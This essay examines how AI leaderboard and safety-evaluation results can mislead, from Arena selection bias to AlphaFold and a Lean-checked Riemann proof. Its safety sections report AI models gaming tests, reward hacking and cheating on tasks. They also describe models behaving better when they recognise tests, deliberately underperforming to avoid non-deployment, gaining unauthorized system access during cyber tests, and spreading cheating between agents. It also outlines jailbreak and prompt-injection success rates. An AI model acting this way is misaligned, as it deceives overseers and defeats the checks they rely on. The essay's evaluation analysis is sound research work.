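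Collecting fresh votes removes the bias only if the evaluator discards the original votes. Suppose the winner of 27 variants has a bias of 22 points from 1,000 votes, and Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes. The original votes are still a third of the total, so about 7 points of bias remain. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no bias but slightly more random error.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

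Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena, and they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about ±21 points, as expected from 1,000 votes.

Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse, and a developer who published only the higher score, 1069, would benefit from it.

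The two sides also disagreed about how large the gain could be. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as fresh votes came in.

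Arena's estimate of 11 points is more realistic for the gain from luck alone. The table gives a similar figure, 14 points, for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. For a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and for a gain of 100 points from 10 versions, they would need one of 65. Noise from 1,000 votes produces a standard deviation of only 11, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the versions. But even a gain of 11 points can change a model's rank when many scores are close together.

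Arena also rejected the charge of favoritism. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew about the option, because they found no private tests by academic laboratories. That is some evidence for their suspicion, but academic laboratories also have fewer models to test.

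Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to the paper's claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of the ranking's data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's figure covered only fully open-source models. Models whose developers publish the parameters but not everything else made up another 29.7% in the paper's count, for a total of nearly 39%.

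### When the best version really is better

Developers usually test versions that differ, so the winner may be both luckier and better than the rest. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. Given the scores' confidence intervals, two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. The first version was therefore probably better, at least at winning votes, but the true gap is likely smaller than 38 points.

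If both the noise and the real differences follow bell curves, we can estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings. Then:

real share of the winner's lead over the average version = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose σ is 11 points. The table shows what to expect when a developer picks the best of 27 versions.

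| Real spread between versions (τ) | Winner's lead in the first test | Lead in a fresh test | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 points | 0 points | 22 points |
| 11 points | 31 points | 15.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 22 points | 49 points | 39 points | 10 points |

In the second and third rows, private testing does help developers find better models, as Arena argued in its defense. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is an artifact, and that part shrinks as the real differences between models grow.

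A developer can estimate τ from the standard deviation of all the versions' scores, whose square should be about τ² + σ². The number of votes gives an estimate of σ, which the developer can check directly by submitting identical copies, as Singh and colleagues did. If 27 versions with 1,000 votes each have scores with a standard deviation of 11 points, noise explains the whole spread, and the winner will probably score near the average on a fresh test. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the winner should keep most of its lead. Outsiders can't do this calculation when they see only the winner's score, which is a good reason to publish every version's score.

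A fresh test on the Arena can't show whether a version is better at anything besides winning votes there. Voters also react to the length and formatting of answers. When Arena adjusted its ratings for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Developers can also train a model for the Arena's questions. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Without Arena data, the model won 23.5% of the comparisons. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A large gain on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so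 the experiment doesn't show how much the training would raise a rating based on human votes.

Tuning of this kind probably explains more of the Llama 4 gap than luck does. With 1,000 votes for each of 27 equally good versions, luck would add about 22 points to the best version's score. In the Aya-Vision-32B experiment, 38 points separated models ten places apart. If the ranking was about as crowded near the top, 22 points would move a model around six places. The two versions of Maverick were 30 places apart. The experimental version would probably have kept most of its rating in a fresh vote, because Meta had optimized it for conversation. Its score was misleading mainly as evidence about the model people could download.

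### What Arena has changed

Arena at first promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In September 2025, it adopted a broader rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough fresh votes. The same month, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

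Arena also began to publish a "rank spread" for each model, the range of ranks consistent with the confidence intervals of all the models' scores. This discourages readers from overinterpreting small gaps between models. But the intervals account only for noise in each model's own votes, so they don't correct for a developer choosing the best of many versions.

In May 2026, Arena began including votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been using, so it adjusted the ratings for both biases.

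The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the confusion over Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

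It has not adopted their two main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on private versions. Developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw any whose results they don't like. The preliminary label is a warning about the winner's curse, but readers can't calculate the size of the effect without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

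Even without publishing that number, Arena could remove the bias by basing the final score only on votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The changelog doesn't explain why.

Arena now earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks, and those companies benefit from being able to keep disappointing results private. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

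## Safety tests with almost no failures or almost total failure

Many safety tests measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task or helping someone make a weapon. A rate near zero may only mean that the test was short, or that the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. A rate near 100% may come from a grader that counts useless answers as dangerous.

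### What a test with no failures can rule out

If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

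A model that completes 300 trials without failing could still fail 1% of the time, or about 10,000 times in a million uses.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the standard prompt, only one model never cheated. Each model attempted each task once per prompt, so even that model's true cheating rate could be as high as about 13%.

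The rule also assumes independent trials. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 10% instead of 1%.

Rare failures may also occur only under particular conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one incident per 47,000 runs. A random sample of 300 of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

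All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Such failures would not have appeared in a correctly isolated environment, no matter how many trials were run.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a low failure rate misleading even when the test is very long, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

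When an automated tester pressed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its political views in 2025, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reports that evaluators saw this behavior in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its published testing report, that Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

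Anthropic still judged the model safe, but it called the behavior an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had often recognized these scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to reflect real behavior.

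Later models have higher figures, but Anthropic has also changed what it measures:

| Model | What the figure counts | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model says it may be in a test | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model privately considers that it may be in a test | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs of awareness that affect a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% |
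| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | 43% |

Only the last four figures are comparable. They come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post about the Mythos 5.2 system card. To get them, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means evaluation awareness seems connected to something the model chose to do.

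As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the effects on behavior had been modest so far, although the model mentioned significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being tested.

The average also hides differences between scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the source of the 29% figure for Mythos Preview, reports that awareness spiked in tests of shutdown resistance and other situations where a failure would matter most. If a model passes 300 trials but recognizes 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 show what it does when it believes the situation is real. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 10% on its failure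 rate in such situations.

A more direct way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this with a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the ordinary prompt, but in 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

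This was a quick experiment with one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 easily recognizes could understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The finding also applies to Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't explain every good result. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that awareness was not the main reason for that model's improvement, because the model also improved on tests where it had too little context to tell a test from ordinary use.

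### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

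| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The researchers also found that the models took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they believed the situation was real. They therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

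Test recognition would have to be very common to explain the whole drop in o3's failure rate from 13% to 0.4%. If o3 recognized none of the tests before training, and after training behaved perfectly whenever it recognized one but otherwise behaved as before, it would have had to recognize 97% of the tests to produce that drop. The training probably had a real effect, but the failure rate in ordinary use could still be several times higher than 0.4%.

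### Low scores on dangerous abilities

A low score on a test of dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, has at least three possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task. The evaluators may have failed to bring out an ability the model has (weak elicitation). Or the model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

Weak elicitation is common in ordinary testing. For example, a restrictive harness partly caused Claude Opus 4.5's low first score on CORE-Bench. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model may also refuse a task it could do. Anthropic therefore also tests versions of its models with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that such a version planned and ran simulated influence campaigns more effectively than Claude Opus 5 did.

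*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to prepare reports on difficult biological problems. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both inability and weak elicitation may have affected the scores. The teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so better software might have produced better reports.

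But the model also made mistakes that software can't explain, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new its ideas were. Even so, graders estimated the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The low feasibility scores therefore don't mean the model was of little help.

In one scenario from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 learned from a document that models would not be deployed if they did too well on a chemistry test. It then deliberately answered some of the questions wrong.

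Such behavior sometimes leaves a statistical trace. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 10 or lower would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so either the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, or the test has a fault, such as a wrong answer key. A model that deliberately scores about 25 would leave no such trace. An evaluator can look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on similar questions. If the copy's score jumps after a few examples, the model probably had much of the ability already.

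### The trial with 153 novices

Even if a model has the relevant knowledge, people may not be able to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but that these tests don't measure hands-on skill. They also don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask.

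In a randomized trial, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs up to about 13%, so AI help did not enable most novices to complete the tasks under the conditions of the trial. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which makes selective analysis an unlikely explanation for the result.

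But the trial does not show that AI made no difference. With only nine successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI help could have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

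The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from the much stronger models available now. It also provides little evidence about people with more training, who could more easily spot a model's mistakes and may need help with only one difficult step.

### Attack success rates near 100%

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the jailbreak works. This rate depends heavily on how they define success.

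In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed that jailbreak papers often claimed success rates near 100%, and argued that such claims were perhaps exaggerated more often than not. When they tried to reproduce one striking published result, the model answered instead of refusing, but its answers were too vague to be much use.

Many graders only checked whether the model had refused. Souly and colleagues built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, whose grader also rates how specific and how convincing each answer is, both from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

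An answer rated 2 for being convincing and 1 for being specific therefore scores only 0.125, although a grader that checks only for refusals would count it as a complete success. If every answer were like this, the refusal-only grader would report 100% and the other method 12.5%.

StrongREJECT agreed with human judgments better than existing methods, which significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. An attack that prevented more refusals could therefore look more effective even if the model's answers were less useful.

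A more detailed grader can still be wrong. The version of the StrongREJECT instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells the grader to give the higher rating when in doubt. Choosing 5 over 4 on both scales raises an answer's score from 0.75 to 1. The rule may suit a developer who would rather overestimate a danger than miss it, but it exaggerates the success of an attack.

Errors of this kind matter most when real successes are rare. If an attack really works on a share r of requests, and a grader recognizes every real success but wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, then:

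measured success rate = r + (1 − r) × f

If f is 20%, an attack that never works appears to succeed 20% of the time, and one that works 90% of the time appears to succeed 92% of the time. If a safety test's true failure rate is 0.5%, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good runs would make the measured rate about three times the true rate.

Allowing more attempts can also push an attack's success rate toward 100%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 94.3% over 15 attempts for attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that used instructions hidden in material the model reads. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would give a 94.3% chance of at least one success.

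A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still fail often over repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of giving way to a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. At that rate, fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never work and an attacker can learn from failures, so evaluators need to measure repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from the single-attempt rate.

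### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models faces 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

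| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheat. But Sol's 1.1% falls between one cheat in 125 (0.8%) and two (1.6%), so there must be more than 125 runs.

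The most pessimistic assumption is that all runs of a scenario turn out the same way, so each model has only 25 independent results. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash would then run from roughly 44% to 82%. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in the test could still have a true cheating rate of up to 12%. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, since Gray Swan's own interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

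An average cheating rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it nearly always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. A company choosing a model would need to see the results for each scenario to know which.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished honeypot benchmark that peralice helped build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw, so its low rate on the honeypots may reflect how easily it recognizes them as tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which protects against contamination, but a model can still recognize an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

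*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the cheating rates of five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more than any other public model in METR's time-horizon tests, but in AISI's tests it cheated in 60 of 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 67, a difference that chance could easily explain.

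Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In the tests Kouremetis describes, the cheating rate across 22 models fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But the anti-cheating prompts made four models cheat more, so changing the prompt could also change the ranking.

Graders can miss cheating or flag it where there is none. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the grader had flagged, the flags looked like mistakes because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed fine. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones described. Someone who trusted the descriptions would have wrongly lowered the cheating rate. Gray Swan's comparison would be more convincing if outside reviewers read a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs from each model, without knowing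 which model produced them.

A low cheating rate may also reflect ability, because a strong model that can finish a task properly has less need for a shortcut. Evaluators should therefore also compare models on tasks that none of them can complete honestly. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is another reason for an independent group to repeat the tests.

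Even a well-replicated difference might not hold when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated on their own cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to use a team of agents would need to test the team, because the cheating rate for single agents could be far below the team's.

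## Extreme results that held up

Some extreme results survive checks that would have exposed a leak, a faulty grader or selective reporting. An early example comes from biology.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested their methods every two years. AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020) describes the 14th round. Between May and August 2020, the organizers posted the sequences of proteins whose structures were unknown. They collected predictions and scored them as laboratory results became available. The score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts within a set distance of the correct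 position.

AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14, a contest in protein structure prediction. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, about 25 points above the next best predictions, according to the journal *Science*. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's entry two years earlier had been impressive but within what was normally expected of academic progress. After CASP14, the organizers declared structure prediction solved for single protein chains.

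The margin made the organizers worry that DeepMind might somehow be cheating, according to a *Science* report quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Blind testing had ruled out training on published answers, but some laboratories already had the structures and could conceivably have leaked them.

Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore added a protein whose structure nobody had solved. It came from the membrane of a species of archaea, an ancient group of microbes, and his team had tried for ten years to work out its structure from X-ray measurements. AlphaFold predicted a three-part protein with two long helical arms, and with that model the team could make sense of its data.

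X-ray measurements record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but they lack some of the information needed to work out the protein's shape. A roughly correct model can supply the missing information, while a wrong one won't reproduce the measurements. Lupas's team could therefore confirm AlphaFold's structure even though the team had been unable to find it and no one could have leaked it. This was only one protein, but AlphaFold had already worked on many others among the blind targets.

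In a press release, CASP reported that AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets, and that the differences between predicted and laboratory structures at that level were about as large as experimental error. A perfect match with every laboratory structure would have been more suspicious, because a program given only a protein's sequence can't reproduce a laboratory's random errors.

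### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, had an even worse record of false claims. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

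A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. One invalid step in the 17 million lines, however plausible, would make it reject the proof, so the check doesn't rely on Alpöge's reputation or Claude's reliability.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. An obvious way to write it in Lean uses natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

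That mistake would do little harm, because no valid proof of a false statement exists. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about where the zeta function equals zero. If Mathlib had defined that function so that it never equals zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a short proof of it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line in Mathlib. It is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge didn't write this line or the definitions behind it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted both.

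Other formal proofs are harder to judge. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

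Alpöge's release also proves a version of the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, for which he supplied the statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes their conditions one at a time to find out what each does. In two of them, changing a strict inequality would let in real zeros off the line and make the statement false.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results of many of the checks and instructions for repeating them. Together, the checks cover most of the ways in which the proof could have been an artifact:

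| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | They match |
| The code assumes what it should prove | A list of every axiom the theorem uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers examined the proof | They accept it |
| Malicious code interferes with the checker | The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that can't run as a program | They accept it |

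Bugs in Lean's kernel were a serious concern because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI might reward hack by exploiting one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI do this to Lean unless someone asked it to.

Breitner supervised the development of con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that a bug in the software used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so Lean also includes a version written in another programming language. Claude wrote con-leche, so an AI from the same family produced both Alpöge's proof and one of its checkers. But the official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof, and nanoda, a separately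 written checker, accepted Alpöge's proof too.

Some checks failed at first. An older copy of con-leche couldn't process the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted the whole proof. Another checker ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 files, which passed with a higher step limit. The reruns gave the checkers more capacity without loosening the rules of logic, so they don't raise the same concern as repeating a failed test until it passes, which can produce an artifact.

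By then mathematicians knew that the proof was correct, but they could not yet follow it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide in which the central inequality still rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove. The check also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. We have to rely on Alpöge's account for that, so the proof is weaker evidence about Claude's ability to work alone than about prime numbers.

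### TheoPhysEval

Few AI tests have answers that a computer can check so completely. The reference answers in *TheoPhysEval*, an evaluation of AI agents in theoretical physics, came from human experts, and some were wrong.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers into numbers that an agent would be unlikely to guess, then ran each agent once with web search and once without.

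| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra at first seemed to have missed several more problems. When the specialists rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right in every case. Correcting the answer key raised the score, as it had with FrontierMath.

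Reviewing only the disagreements may have left some of Astra's wrong answers marked correct, but only where the specialist made the same mistake. This is most plausible where the specialist used AI for help. Chandra and colleagues say some specialists did, so they also can't rule out that answers leaked.

Astra got 46 of the answers without web search, so it could not have looked them up. The team also published every problem, so other physicists can redo the calculations. Based on one run of 50 problems, a rough 95% interval for Astra's true success rate is 89% to nearly 100%. The problems were well-defined calculations that extend known methods, and Chandra and colleagues still think agents need human experts to choose good problems.

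The score would have been hard to believe a short time earlier. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the leading models failed most of its research-level problems.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations. The agent enters a simple game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November the top score was 100%.

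| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests the models itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it explains the two harnesses behind the September scores. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter, made for OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

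The gap between the two columns therefore seems to come mostly from memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. A harness can inflate a score if its programmers build in knowledge of particular games, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter does this. The 100% is a fair measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

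Scores from the standard harness are better for comparing developers. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the same harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz, so it beat GPT-6.2 Astra there, even though GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter.

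Even on the standard harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is enormous, and ARC Prize's procedures make the usual artifacts less likely. ARC Prize verifies a score only if it comes from hidden tasks, because public scores can be much higher. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that on an older version of the benchmark, one program scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on hidden ones, while another scored 42% and 43%. Harder hidden tasks may explain some of the first program's drop, since three ordinary language models also did worse on them.

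The hidden tasks could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers, a risk that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges. ARC Prize requires developers not to retain the data, but outsiders can't easily confirm that they comply. ARC Prize also publishes replays of runs, which show how a model explored a game. Very little exploration could be a sign that the model had already been trained on the game.

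ARC Prize's annual contest provides some independent support. Its winning programs can run offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best one scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. High scores on this kind of task therefore don't require a commercial developer's servers.

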